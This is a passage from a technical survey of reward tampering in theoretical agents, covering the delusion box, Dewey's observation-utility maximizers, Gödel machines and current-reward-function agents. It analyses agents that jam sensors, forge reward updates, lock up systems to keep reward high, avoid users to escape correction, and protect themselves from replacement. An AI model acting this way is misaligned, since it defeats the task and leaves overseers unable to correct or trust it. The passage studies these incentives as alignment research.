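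Suppose the vacuum plans 1,000 steps ahead. In the hall, there is a 1% risk at each step that its owner will pick it up and install the simpleton. In a cupboard, the risk is 0.1%. Without a box, the vacuum receives a reward of 0.6 per step in the hall for about 100 steps, or 60 in total, and nothing in the cupboard, so it cleans. With a box, it receives 1 per step wherever it is, for about 100 steps in the hall or 632 in the cupboard, so it goes into the cupboard. An agent that cared only about its own code would do the same.

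The equivalence requires that the environment can install only the original program or the simpleton. If it could also install a different program that keeps the box set to 1, the reward learner would have no reason to avoid that replacement, while the survival agent would. The box must also be able to deliver the false reward alongside the full output of the inner environment, so that the agent can still detect threats while deluding itself. Finally, the agent must know the true environment. For agents that are still learning, Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume similar behavior, identical in the limit, and they extend the result to real-world reinforcement learners "under reasonable circumstances".

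They only sketch how the other agents would behave. The goal-seeker faces a conflict because the box replaces observations it may need to stay alive. It might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal honestly, if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeker is close to the survival agent when its only possible replacement is a simpleton that passes true observations through, because it would then make many prediction errors. It too has to choose between watching for danger, which brings errors, and staying blind.

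The knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a simpler, related agent that gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent must preserve its code to be surprised, but preserving its code doesn't guarantee surprises, so it must also seek them out.

### How far the arguments reach

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and the support for them "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard agrees that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. He also notes that they do not depend on AIXI's particular prior, and that they still hold when a single probabilistic model of the world replaces the mixture of many programs. Later authors have cited the work less cautiously. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* refers to AIXI's "eventual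 degeneration into reward hijacking" as an established fact.

The claim that a reward learner will use the delusion box depends on P(DB), the probability the agent assigns to the box, and the assumption about exploration is its weak point. The survival agent stopped exploring because the expected loss looked too large, an argument whose method Ring and Orseau take from an earlier one about AIXI. A reward learner can likewise stop exploring before it has found the box. *AIXIjs* describes an extreme case in which an agent's prior gave a high probability to traps on all the neighboring squares. The agent sat in its corner for the whole run, because it lost 1 per step by waiting and would have lost 5 per step forever in a trap. Such an agent would never discover a delusion box, however much it would gain from one. The thresholds hold for an agent that already believes in the box, but they don't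 establish how many agents will come to believe in it.

The secrecy of d matters as much. In practice an owner may notice fluff on the sensor. Suppose the vacuum receives a reward of 0.6 per step for cleaning, with no risk of replacement. Suppose also that an owner who catches it using the box installs the simpleton. Over 1,000 steps, cleaning yields 600. If the owner catches the vacuum with probability 0.2% per step, using the box yields only about 432, so the vacuum cleans. A survival agent in the same position would also leave the box alone, but would have no reason to clean. The reward learner and the survival agent can therefore behave differently once the world can inspect the box.

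The model also protects part of the agent from the environment, which can rewrite the agent's code but can't slow down the computer that runs it or tamper with the record of past actions and observations. The same two researchers, Orseau and Ring, addressed both limits in 2012. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* lets the environment change the agent's memory, and *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* proposes a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes within its own limits of time and space.

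Three of the four agents want the box because their utility comes from the observations that leave it, regardless of how d has changed those observations. The history records d as part of every action, and the prediction-seeker uses it, but only to predict the next observation. The knowledge-seeker's utility discounts what the box adds because ρ(h) also depends on the actions, so an agent that sets the box to output zeros learns nothing from seeing them. A designer could build the same kind of check into other utility functions by scoring the actions along with the observations, as Dewey's observation-utility maximizers can, or by scoring the agent's model of the world, as Hibbard proposes.

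## Dewey's observation-utility maximizers

Daniel Dewey proposed changing one term in AIXI's equation. AIXI ranks its plans by the sum of rewards. The agent in Dewey's *Learning What to Value* ranks them by a function U of everything it will have done and observed by the last step, m. In the notation used for AIXI:

```
AIXI:    a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ  (r_k + … + r_m)        · W
Dewey:   a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ  U(a_1 o_1 … a_m o_m)   · W
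```

Dewey calls this agent an observation-utility maximizer, a slightly misleading name because U also takes actions as input. U is fixed and known to the agent, whereas the value learner, Dewey's main proposal, is uncertain about U and treats its history as evidence about which U is correct.

A reward maximizer is the special case in which each observation includes a reward and U adds up the rewards. The rewards before step k are the same whatever the agent does next, so including them does not change which action ranks highest, as long as every possible environment program keeps producing output. Ring and Orseau's agents also fit the form, because at any given decision each one maximizes a weighted sum of utilities over the stages of a history, and that sum is a function of the whole history.

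Dewey claims that an observation-utility maximizer will not rewrite U, falsify its memories or corrupt its sensors. The claims about U and memory rest on how the equation scores the future, while the claim about sensors depends on what the designers put into U.

### Rewriting U and falsifying memories

Suppose the robot vacuum's U adds up its dust readings, and the robot has 2,000 steps left. Cleaning the hall gives 0.6 per step, or 1,200 in total. The robot could instead install a new function that gives every history the maximum score. It would then have no reason to clean, and if it stood still, its readings would be 0. The robot makes this choice with its present U, which scores that future at 0 because it counts only dust readings, not the new function's scores.

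The same argument applies to memory. If the robot edits its records to show fifty perfect readings that never happened, it may later believe them. But when it decides whether to edit them, it applies U to the actions and observations that would really occur, including the edit. The false records add nothing to the total and may lead the robot to worse choices later.

Both arguments show that the agent gains nothing by tampering in these ways, but not that it would protect U or its memory. The max signs in the equation assume that the agent will keep choosing by U, with a correct record of the past, at every later step. Suppose a corner of the hall gives a reading of 0.7 but contains a magnet that would wipe U from the robot's chip. Under the equation, one step in that corner is worth 0.7 plus 1,999 ordinary steps at 0.6, or 1,200.1, so the robot drives in. A robot that predicted its own behavior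 after the wipe would expect only 0.7 and stay away. Predicting this takes a model like Ring and Orseau's mortal agents, in which the environment can return different code. The designers of current-reward-function agents also have to decide whether the planner should foresee such changes.

A dispute over an early draft of Dewey's paper was about whether the agent could modify its present U. In April 2011, Tim Tyler (2011) recommended the draft in a newsgroup thread, also titled *Learning What to Value*. Curt Welch objected that any real machine needs hardware to calculate the expected value, so it can be seen as two machines, one that calculates a value and one that picks actions to maximize the first one's output. The calculating hardware is part of the world, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would find that it can modify it, just as a reward learner would. Tyler agreed that such systems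 would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he still saw some difference. Designers who build the critic into the agent can wire the goal in directly, whereas an agent with an outside critic has to work out the goal from a reward signal.

In online discussion of the draft, Dewey answered that the agent tries to bring about histories that score highly by its current U, not to maximize the score it will later assign. Whether this meets Welch's objection depends on how the machine picks its actions. If it feeds predicted histories into the calculator and compares the results, altering the calculator afterwards changes none of the numbers it compares. If it learns by trial which actions were followed by high outputs, then the calculator's output is a reward signal, and Welch is right. Welch and Tyler disagreed partly about how people would build the machines. Welch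 expected practical machines to learn by trial, repeating whatever had worked best in similar situations, because he thought no machine could predict what a hundred others of its own size would do. Tyler expected machines to plan by predicting their future sense inputs, at a high level of abstraction and only when they had a decision to make.

### Corrupting the sensors

An agent that scores the future with its present U can still corrupt its sensors, because the readings from a jammed sensor are part of the history. If U adds up all readings, the two-step vacuum still jams its sensor.

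Dewey's claim therefore assumes a properly designed U. Tampering leaves evidence in the history, he argues, and such a U will treat later observations as unreliable. Three versions of U for the two-step vacuum give different results:

| What U adds up | Start in the kitchen | Jam the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 1.3 | 2 |
| Readings up to the first jam, nothing afterwards | 1.3 | 0 |
| Readings up to the first jam, then the dust that each action is expected to remove | 1.3 | 0.6 |

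Either of the last two versions keeps the robot cleaning, but they differ if fluff accidentally blocks the sensor. If the second version counts such an accident as a jam, every continuation then scores the same, so the robot has no reason to clean or even to clear the fluff. The third version keeps the robot working, but the designers have to build into U an estimate of how much dust each action removes.

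In this example, jamming is a single named action. A real robot turns its wheels and brushes, and it jams the sensor through a long series of such movements that happens to pass through a pile of fluff. U has to identify that series as jamming. If U identifies 99 of the 100 ways to force a reading of 1, the remaining way is still worth 2, and the agent will choose it once it knows about it. A U that classifies too much as tampering also causes trouble. When the owner wipes the sensor clean, the relation between floor and reading changes, and if U counted this as tampering, the robot would have a reason to avoid its owner.

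Dewey's agent plans with the same observations that U scores. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent has less reason to falsify its input, since it may need the information. This protection does not depend on U, but it disappears if the reward function has its own sensor. It is also weak for the vacuum, which can drive to the hall without the dust reading.

### Why the goal-seeker still deludes itself

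Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also has a utility function defined on its history, yet it uses the delusion box. It does so because its utility function, u(h) = g(o₁, …, o_|h|), depends on the observations but not on the actions, which include the box program d.

The vacuum's goal is to receive four reports of "clean". Its honest and deluded histories differ in that only the deluded one contains programs that write the reports, but g does not depend on that difference, so the goal counts as reached in both.

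We can replace g with a function that also receives d and counts a report only if the box was passing observations through unchanged. The plan that uses the box is then worth 0, however confident the agent is that a box exists, while honest cleaning is still worth up to 2^(−10). The agent therefore cleans, whereas with g it preferred the box once it gave a probability of 1/64 to the box existing. A function that receives d can sometimes recover the true reading. If the box adds 0.3 to every reading, U can subtract 0.3. If the box writes a constant, the true reading is lost and U can only ignore what the agent receives.

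The two papers are therefore compatible. Dewey's claim is about functions that make good use of the whole history, while Ring and Orseau's result is about functions that use only the observations, or only the reward. Ring and Orseau also say that designers may need a great deal of effort to make a utility function work as intended. The delusion box is an easy case for Dewey because every falsified observation passes through d, which is a separate entry in the history. If the robot falsifies its readings by moving through fluff, there is no such entry, and U has to identify the tampering from ordinary movements.

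### A reward function that always exists

Everitt and colleagues call a reward function history-based if it depends on all the actions and observations so far, and they identify Dewey's agent with one that maximizes such a function. In Claim 7, they state that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever there is a deterministic policy, one that fixes a single action for every possible history, that reliably performs the task. Since the history contains every action, the function can give reward only if the agent has followed the policy so far.

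Their example is a small grid in which the agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles, to its upper right, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to the lens. An agent that maximizes this reward would cover its whole view with fake diamonds and then look at the goal area. The history-based function gives reward only if the agent steps up once, steps right once and then stops, which gathers the diamond.

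Anyone who can write that function already has the policy and could install it directly, so the agent's ability to plan adds nothing. Designers want a function that detects when a task is finished and an agent that searches for efficient ways to finish it. Detection has to depend on the observations, which makes it hard when the agent can influence how the observations relate to the world.

The condition in the claim can also fail. If a vacuum's sensor has never worked and only one of two rooms is dirty, no policy reliably sends the vacuum to the dirty room. In random or unknown environments, the observations generally have to provide some information about the task.

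History-based reward does not generally prevent reward-function tampering either. Once the agent has installed a new reward function, the original no longer determines whether it gets reward. Welch had this case in mind, where the agent responds to whatever number its hardware later produces. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining history-based functions with other designs that remove the incentive to change the reward function.

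### Any agent can be written in this form

The construction behind Claim 7 also works for bad behavior. In his draft, Dewey took an arbitrary agent A, whose next action is a function of its history, and let U be 1 if every action in the history is the one A would have taken and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this U behaves exactly like A. Dewey wanted to show that all observation-utility maximizers share a characteristic behavior, as he had argued for reward maximizers, but his proof ruled this out by showing that every agent is an observation-utility maximizer. The published paper omits the proof.

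The construction covers even agents that seem irrational. Suppose a robot picks the hall over the kitchen, the kitchen over the bedroom and the bedroom over the hall. Giving each room a single score can't produce these choices, because the hall would have to score both higher and lower than the bedroom. A function of the history can produce them, because it can score "chose the hall when offered the hall or the kitchen" separately from "chose the hall when offered the bedroom or the hall".

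One online commenter objected that the maximizer has to contain a copy of A to find out what A would do, so assigning that action a utility of 1 adds nothing. Another replied that the construction still meets the definition of a utility maximizer and refutes the common complaint that no utility function could describe some agents, including people. The proof shows that A can be represented as a utility maximizer, but it doesn't provide the predictions the first commenter wanted.

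The observation-utility form therefore can't by itself support Dewey's claims about tampering. Even the claim that the agent is unlikely to rewrite U, which seems to follow from the equation alone, needs an assumption about what U values. Suppose a robot rewrites its own U on its first step. The matching utility function values exactly that, so the corresponding observation-utility maximizer rewrites U too. Dewey allowed for this exception in the discussion, saying that such an agent is unlikely to alter its utility function unless that function directly values the alteration.

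The objection has less force against Dewey's use of the form, since he was proposing a way to build agents rather than explain existing ones. Once the designers fix U, the prior and the last step, the equation determines what the agent does, apart from ties. The form also regains some predictive content if theorists restrict what U may depend on. For instance, if U depends only on which room the robot ends up in, no U reproduces the circular choices.

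Another commenter argued that reward learners are almost as flexible. A designer who could give a reward learner false memories before switching it on could make it produce any finite sequence of actions. But those memories would only change the learner's beliefs about how to get reward. It would still switch to a better route to reward if it came to believe one existed, whereas a maximizer of Dewey's U for agent A would not.

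### General utility functions for AIXI

Dewey's equation assumes that U has an expected value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI's sum of rewards can never exceed the number of steps, but a freely chosen U may have no such bound. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) shows that if an agent's hypotheses include all computable functions and its utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof needs further assumptions, one of which de Blanc concedes may not be plausible. A program's weight halves with each extra bit, but the utility of the history it produces can grow much faster. For example, a 100-bit program has weight 2^(−100), but it might output a history with utility 2^1,000. If utility keeps growing faster than the weights shrink, the terms of the sum never approach zero.

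In their December 2025 paper on utility functions for AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter extend the agent to any continuous utility function, meaning one where the range of utilities that a history's continuations can have shrinks to zero as the history grows longer. They show that an optimal policy exists for any such function but may not exist without continuity. In their example, the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first step at which it takes action 1. Waiting one more step always gives a higher reward, but never taking action 1 gives none, so no policy is optimal.

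If the sets of actions and observations are finite, a continuous utility function is bounded, so de Blanc's problem does not arise. Continuity also affects how designers can penalize tampering. Suppose U is a discounted sum of readings, but falls to 0 if the robot ever jams its sensor. However long the robot has behaved well, a later jam could still reduce U to 0. The range of values U could take therefore does not shrink toward a single value, and the existence proof does not cover this U. If a jam cancels only the readings after it, U is continuous, because discounting makes later readings count for less and less.

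Histories that break off are the harder problem, because no algorithm can filter out all the programs that stop producing output. In Dewey's equation, W counts only programs that produce all m outputs, so a history that breaks off contributes nothing, even if the agent had already done well. Suppose an agent has collected 10 units of reward and has one step left. Action 1 gives a certain reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 3 but has a ½ probability of ending the interaction before the reward arrives.

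| What the agent adds up | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward only, as in AIXI | 1 | 1.5 |
| All reward, with broken-off histories worth 0 | 11 | 6.5 |
| All reward, with broken-off histories keeping what they earned | 11 | 11.5 |

A utility function U that adds up all rewards reproduces AIXI's choice only if it also assigns values to unfinished histories, as Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions do.

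How to score unfinished histories depends on what the missing probability means. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret it as the agent's estimate of its probability of death. Death is then equivalent to moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever, so the zero point of the reward scale matters. In Wyeth and Hutter's example from the first section, always choosing the safe action 1 was worth 1, and always choosing the risky action 2 was worth ⅔. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −2 and −⅓, so the agent now prefers the action likely to kill it. Martin and colleagues studied such suicidal behavior in agents whose rewards are negative.

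On Wyeth and Hutter's alternative reading, ignorance, a program that stops has simply stopped making predictions. The agent's beliefs are then a whole set of probability distributions, each of which fills in the missing probability differently. One way to choose is to value each policy by its lowest expected utility over that set, which a formula called the Choquet integral computes. In the example the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. Let V be the value of always choosing action 2:

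```
death:       V = ½ · (1 + V/2) + ½ · 0    so  V = 2/3
ignorance:   V = ½ · (1 + V/2) + ½ · 1    so  V = 4/3
```

Action 1 has value 1 under either interpretation, so an agent that interprets the gap as death chooses action 1, and an agent that interprets it as ignorance chooses action 2. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation has a total reward of 0, and both interpretations give AIXI's usual value.

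The pessimistic rule has the technical advantage that if an algorithm can approximate U from below, an algorithm can also approximate the best achievable value from below. Under the death reading, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter do not think this advantage justifies pessimism, and they suggest there might be a better-founded way to redistribute the missing probability. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading, and describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

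The existence result for observation-utility maximizers does not depend on how U treats tampering. It guarantees an optimal policy for a discounted U whether U counts the readings of a jammed sensor or ignores them.

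## Judging the future by today's reward function

Dewey's U never changes, but manufacturers revise the reward programs of real machines, and a machine may be able to revise its own. A model of such an agent has to specify which version of the function scores its plans. Jürgen Schmidhuber faced this problem when he designed a program that could rewrite all of its own code.

### The Gödel machine

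Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part interacts with the world and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other starts from axioms about the hardware, the program itself, the environment and a utility function u, and searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine switches, and the new program may replace anything, including the proof searcher. The value of leaving the code alone includes the better rewrites that the searcher might find later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for them.

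Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own code, including its utility function u. People asked him whether it might switch to a bogus utility function that promises big rewards. He answered that it can't, because it must first prove that the rewrite is useful according to the present u.

How much protection this gives depends on what u contains. In Schmidhuber's main example, u is the expected sum of the reward inputs the machine will receive in its lifetime. Suppose the robot vacuum is a Gödel machine with this u. Forging an update to its reward program would raise the reward inputs that u adds up without changing u, so the machine could prove that the forgery is useful. Schmidhuber writes that in environments where repeating one pleasure-giving action forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

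To protect the reward program as well, the planner has to apply that program itself instead of adding up its future outputs. Everitt and colleagues (2021) trace this idea to Schmidhuber and call it current-reward-function optimization. Write Θ_t for the reward function implemented at step t, and R(s; Θ) for the reward that the function Θ gives to state s. For an agent that chooses at step k, the two objectives are:

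```
Standard learner:               expected value of  Σ R(s_t; Θ_t)
Current-reward-function agent:  expected value of  Σ R(s_t; Θ_k)

Both sums run over the later steps, t = k+1 … m.
```

The two sums differ in only one subscript. A forged update changes Θ_(k+1) and every later reward function, which raises the first sum. The second sum contains none of those functions, and the agent can't change Θ_k because that function was already in place when the agent chose.

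The 2021 paper describes a hypothetical automated system administrator that finds a variable in the computer's memory that tracks its own reward almost perfectly. A standard learner raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it. A current-reward-function agent would also predict that this leaves the owners with a computer they can't use, but it would score that outcome with today's function, which rewards the computer's performance and integrity.

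To judge future states by its current reward function, an agent must be able to compute the reward of states it has never visited, which Everitt and colleagues call query access. They expect this to be feasible in many applications because the reward function is usually a program, but the program must accept the agent's predicted states as input. A planner that learns to predict its reward signal from experience is similar but lacks the protection against reward tampering. If it happens to alter its reward function and receives a high reward, its reward predictor, if accurate, will assign the same reward to doing so again, and the planner will aim for it.

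Designers might prefer an agent that always uses the reward function it started with. That agent has to remember the function, so in practice it uses the function as it currently remembers it, and nearly the same analysis applies.

### Finding instrumental goals in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyze these agents with causal influence diagrams. The nodes in these diagrams are chance events, the agent's decisions, and the utilities whose sum the agent maximizes. An arrow into a chance event or a utility represents causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

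An instrumental goal is something the agent can bring about and that raises what it maximizes. In the graph, a variable can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its utilities. Before looking for paths, the analyst deletes any arrow into a decision whose information can't help the agent choose better. For a standard learner, one path is

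```
a_1 → Θ_2 → reward at step 2
```

so the graph does not rule out that the agent will want to change its reward function.

A path in the graph doesn't prove that the agent will want to tamper with its reward program. If the program already gives the maximum reward in every state, the path is still there but the agent gains nothing by tampering. A missing path does prove that the agent has no instrumental goal of tampering, as long as the graph includes every influence in the model.

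A current-reward-function agent has no arrow from Θ_2 to the rewards that the first decision serves, because Θ_1 scores them all. A longer path may remain:

```
a_1 → Θ_2 → a_2 → s_3 → reward at step 3, scored by Θ_1
```

At step 2, the agent acts on the reward function in force at that step, but its action affects a state that Θ_1 scores. Its choices can therefore be time-inconsistent, meaning that a later choice may undo what an earlier one was meant to achieve. The designers must decide whether the planner takes this into account.

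### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

In a small grid world from Everitt and colleagues, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Each diamond there earns Θ_diamond per step, and each rock earns Θ_rock. These two parameters make up the implemented reward function. Each has its own tile in the grid, and its value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on that tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. In the version with a user in the grid, the implemented function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it when they meet the agent.

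In this example, there are three rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all of them. The reward function initially gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond.

The standard learner steps on the diamond tile, so that both parameters are +1, and pushes everything into the goal area.

The time-inconsistency-considering agent plans backwards from the last step. For every state and every reward function that might then be in force, it works out which action is best under that function. It then does the same for each earlier step, taking the later choices as given. It therefore predicts that after a correction it would deliver the diamond and leave the rocks, which is worth −1 under today's reward function. It avoids the user and delivers three rocks instead, which is worth 3.

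The time-inconsistency-ignoring agent plans as if it will keep optimizing today's reward function whatever happens, so meeting the user makes no difference to the total reward it predicts. It sets off to collect rocks and, if it meets the user along the way, accepts the correction. From the next step it plans with the corrected function, removes any rocks it has already delivered, and brings the diamond.

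| Agent | Goal area at the end | Reward signal per step | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 3 rocks, 1 diamond | 4 | −2 |
| Considering | 3 rocks | 3 | −3 |
| Ignoring, after meeting the user | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The considering agent has not changed the reward function, yet the user likes its result least in this example. Avoiding the user still counts as tampering under the 2021 definition. The ignoring agent does well only because the user reached it. Otherwise, it too would have delivered three rocks.

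The vacuum example shows how much a considering agent will give up to avoid a correction. Suppose its program mistakenly pays 1 per step for cleaning the hall and 0.2 for the kitchen, and ten steps remain. The owner, who wants the kitchen cleaned, is waiting in the doorway with a corrected program. If the vacuum goes through the doorway, it will spend ten steps in the kitchen, worth 2 under today's function. A two-step detour leaves eight steps in the hall, worth 8. The considering vacuum therefore prefers any detour shorter than eight steps. The ignoring vacuum values the doorway at 10 because it assumes it will still clean the hall, so it goes through the doorway and gets the correction.

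### Three assumptions

The diagrams imply that a considering agent may have an instrumental goal of preserving its reward function, while an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of changing or preserving it. The ignoring agent plans as if a_2 will serve Θ_1, so knowing Θ_2 doesn't help it plan a_2. The analyst can therefore delete the arrow from Θ_2 to a_2, which leaves no path from Θ_2 to a reward.

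The claim about the ignoring agent assumes that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. These conditions also explain why a considering agent prefers preserving its function to improving it. If they hold, replacing the function can affect the score under today's function only through the agent's later actions. An agent that kept today's function could take the same actions, or others that score higher by that function, so no replacement can beat keeping it.

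A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues mention research on programs that can read one another's code, where an agent may need to change its reward function to make good contracts. Suppose the neighbors' robot reads each visitor's reward program and opens a connecting door only if the program rewards sharing the charger. The vacuum can then reach more floor by rewriting its reward program. An ignoring vacuum would do so, wrongly expecting to keep serving its old reward function behind the door.

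An update to the reward function is uninformative if it gives the agent no useful new information about the world. Suppose the manufacturer knows from the owner's complaints which of two rooms is dirty and sends an update that raises the reward for cleaning that room. The vacuum can then learn from the update where the dust is. Even if the vacuum plans by today's reward function, it gains from getting the update early, and it might send false fault reports to trigger one. The analyst can't delete the arrow from Θ_2 to a_2 in this case, because the information helps the vacuum choose a_2.

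A reward function is state-based if it scores states of the world and not the reward functions that will be in force later. Suppose the makers of a robot vacuum add a bonus for running the newest version of the reward program. Today's function then rewards a change to the function itself, so it is not state-based. A vacuum that can forge an update can collect the bonus by installing a program with a high version number.

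### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Before the 2021 paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compared three similar agents without diagrams. In its model, each action has one component that acts on the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The model deliberately exaggerates what a machine can do to itself, because if an agent that can make any modification at any time leaves itself alone, an agent with fewer options will too.

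| Agent | Utility function that scores later steps | Later actions, as planned, come from | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one in force at each step | either policy | promotes it | becoming a survival agent |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present policy | none either way | damaging itself |
| Realistic | the present one | the policy in force at each step | discourages it | resisting correction |

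The hedonistic agent corresponds to the standard learner, the ignorant one to the time-inconsistency-ignoring agent, and the realistic one to the considering agent.

The 2016 paper's running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent discovers a bug that lets it enter a command instead of a move, setting its utility function to return 1 for every history. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, this command secures a hedonistic agent the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Afterwards the agent can play any move without lowering its total, as long as nobody restores the old function. In the worst case, it becomes much like the survival agent to which Ring and Orseau compared their reward learner. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper leaves open the exact conditions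 for each outcome.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that the ignorant agent gives the same value to any two plans that differ only in what they do to the agent itself. Nothing in its calculation therefore keeps it from breaking itself. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would not count the later losses from the damage, so it would take that route if it were slightly shorter.

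Their main theorem is that if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal according to the initial utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent considers adopting a policy that would act worse than its present one after some possible observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation a positive probability, so adopting that policy would lower its expected utility. An optimal agent therefore never adopts it, and the same argument applies at each later step. The chess agent leaves the bug alone because a later self that gets full utility for any move would win fewer games.

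Hibbard had already proved that his agent would not modify its utility function, but that agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 paper points out that even an ignorant agent would leave itself alone under this rule. Hibbard's result therefore shows that some optimal agent does not modify itself. The newer theorem lets the agent break ties in any way and shows that no optimal agent makes a harmful modification. Harmless modifications, such as faster code that chooses the same actions, remain possible. Designers also don't have to add a self-modification penalty to the utility function, and such a penalty might have ruled out these improvements.

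The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's actual choices lead to, so a later policy may act badly in situations that should never arise. It also assumes that the agent knows what each action will do to its code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues say an important next step is to replace this knowledge with a general ability to learn about self-modification.

They also assume that the environment's responses don't depend on how the agent modifies itself. Orseau and Ring's 2011 paper on self-modification used an equivalent way of valuing the future, but in environments that can read the agent's code. There, a realistic agent accepts a genuine Simpleton Gambit because its present utility function assigns a higher value to giving up its ability to choose. An agent that plans this way protects its goal, but will give up its own code when that serves the goal better.

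### Accidents and corrections

Everitt, Filan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. This favors the realistic agent, yet its counterpart in the grid with the user, the considering agent, did worst. The two papers measure performance differently. The 2016 paper uses the initial utility function and tacitly assumes that it captures what the designers want, but in the grid the initial function is wrong.

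Designers who trust their first reward function have reason to want a considering agent, which protects the function against magnets, software faults and hackers, while designers who expect to find mistakes in it have reason to want an ignoring agent. I'm not sure which is better in general, since that depends on how likely mistakes and accidents are.

An accident can also change a considering agent's reward function despite its defenses, and the agent will then defend the damaged function. Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe a variant of the grid in which two characters chase the agent: an expert, who gives correct feedback about the reward parameters, and a fool, who approves of everything. At first the considering agent runs from both. If the expert catches it first, it then runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it then runs only from the expert. The ignoring agent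 runs from neither, so whoever reaches it sets its goal, and the designers have to make correct feedback much more likely to arrive than incorrect feedback.

Designers may want an agent to do more than accept corrections. Everitt and colleagues adapt three requirements from earlier work on corrigibility, or cooperation with correction. The agent should have no incentive to prevent updates to its objective, should keep the update mechanism working, and should avoid changes to the world that are hard to reverse and that the user may later object to. An ignoring agent meets the first requirement but usually fails the other two.

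In one example, an agent can start an unstoppable diamond-making process, and its current function rewards every diamond. The agent may know the user well enough to predict that after a million diamonds the user will want no more and change the reward function. An ignoring agent starts the process anyway, because today's function also rewards the diamonds made after the first million. The user's later correction will change the agent but won't stop the process. For the same reason, an ignoring vacuum has no incentive to repair a broken wireless receiver, even if it gets all its updates through that receiver.

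Designers can try to add what is missing to the reward function, such as a negative reward for stepping on the parameter tiles. An ignoring agent would then avoid the tiles. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether anyone can write such penalties reliably for more complex environments.

They also note that an agent can consider changes to some parts of itself and ignore changes to others. Suppose that the vacuum's reward function depends on the updates it has received and on the physical state of its chip. Its planner could assume that it will receive no new updates but correctly predict what a magnet would do to the chip. This vacuum would avoid magnets and let its owner install a new program. The design works only as far as the planner can tell the two causes apart. A hacker's update, for instance, would arrive by the same route as the owner's, so the vacuum would not resist it.

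Keeping an agent ignorant of its own changes may take some care. The agent plans as if its later actions will serve its current function, when they will serve the later one, and an agent that learns about its own behavior from experience might learn this too. Which of the two ways of planning a trained agent ends up with may depend on the learning algorithm. But the 2016 paper notes that an agent doesn't have to believe the false assumption to plan by it, because it could know all about self-modification and still maximize the ignorant value function.

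### What the function receives

So far the reward function has scored the state of the world directly. But the vacuum's program receives only sensor readings, so a current-reward-function vacuum maximizes the expected value of Σ R(o_t; Θ_k). This is the agent from the first section that applies the original program to its readings, and it still jams its sensor.

The diagram contains a path that the change of subscript leaves in place:

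```
a_1 → sensor → o_2 → reward at step 2, scored by Θ_1
```

The path doesn't pass through any later reward function, so it makes no difference whether the agent considers changes to that function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the same warning in their chess example. Their theorem shows that a realistic agent won't replace its utility function, but the agent may still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

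Input tampering can also undo the ignoring agent's openness to correction. Suppose an ignoring vacuum has jammed its sensor and has 1,000 steps left. If the owner cleans the sensor, the vacuum expects readings of 0.6 from the hall, or 600 in total, instead of 1,000. Cleaning the sensor changes the world rather than the reward function, so the vacuum takes it into account when planning. The vacuum would let the owner install a new reward program, but it has a reason to hide from an owner who comes to clean the sensor. If the owner intends to do both in one visit, the vacuum hides and the new program isn't installed.

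The designers could also make the planner assume that its sensor will always work as it does now, but then it would not protect the sensor from fluff. Everitt and colleagues instead change the reward function's input from the sensor's readings to the agent's beliefs about the state of the world.

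## Utility computed from the agent's model of the world

Bill Hibbard's paper on model-based utility proposes computing utility from what the agent has inferred about the world, to keep the agent from jamming its sensor. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, whom he can't see or hear, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He judges their well-being by his mental model of the house, and because he cares about them, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

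### From history to model to utility

Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from its history h, by choosing the program q that best combines a good fit with a short length:

```
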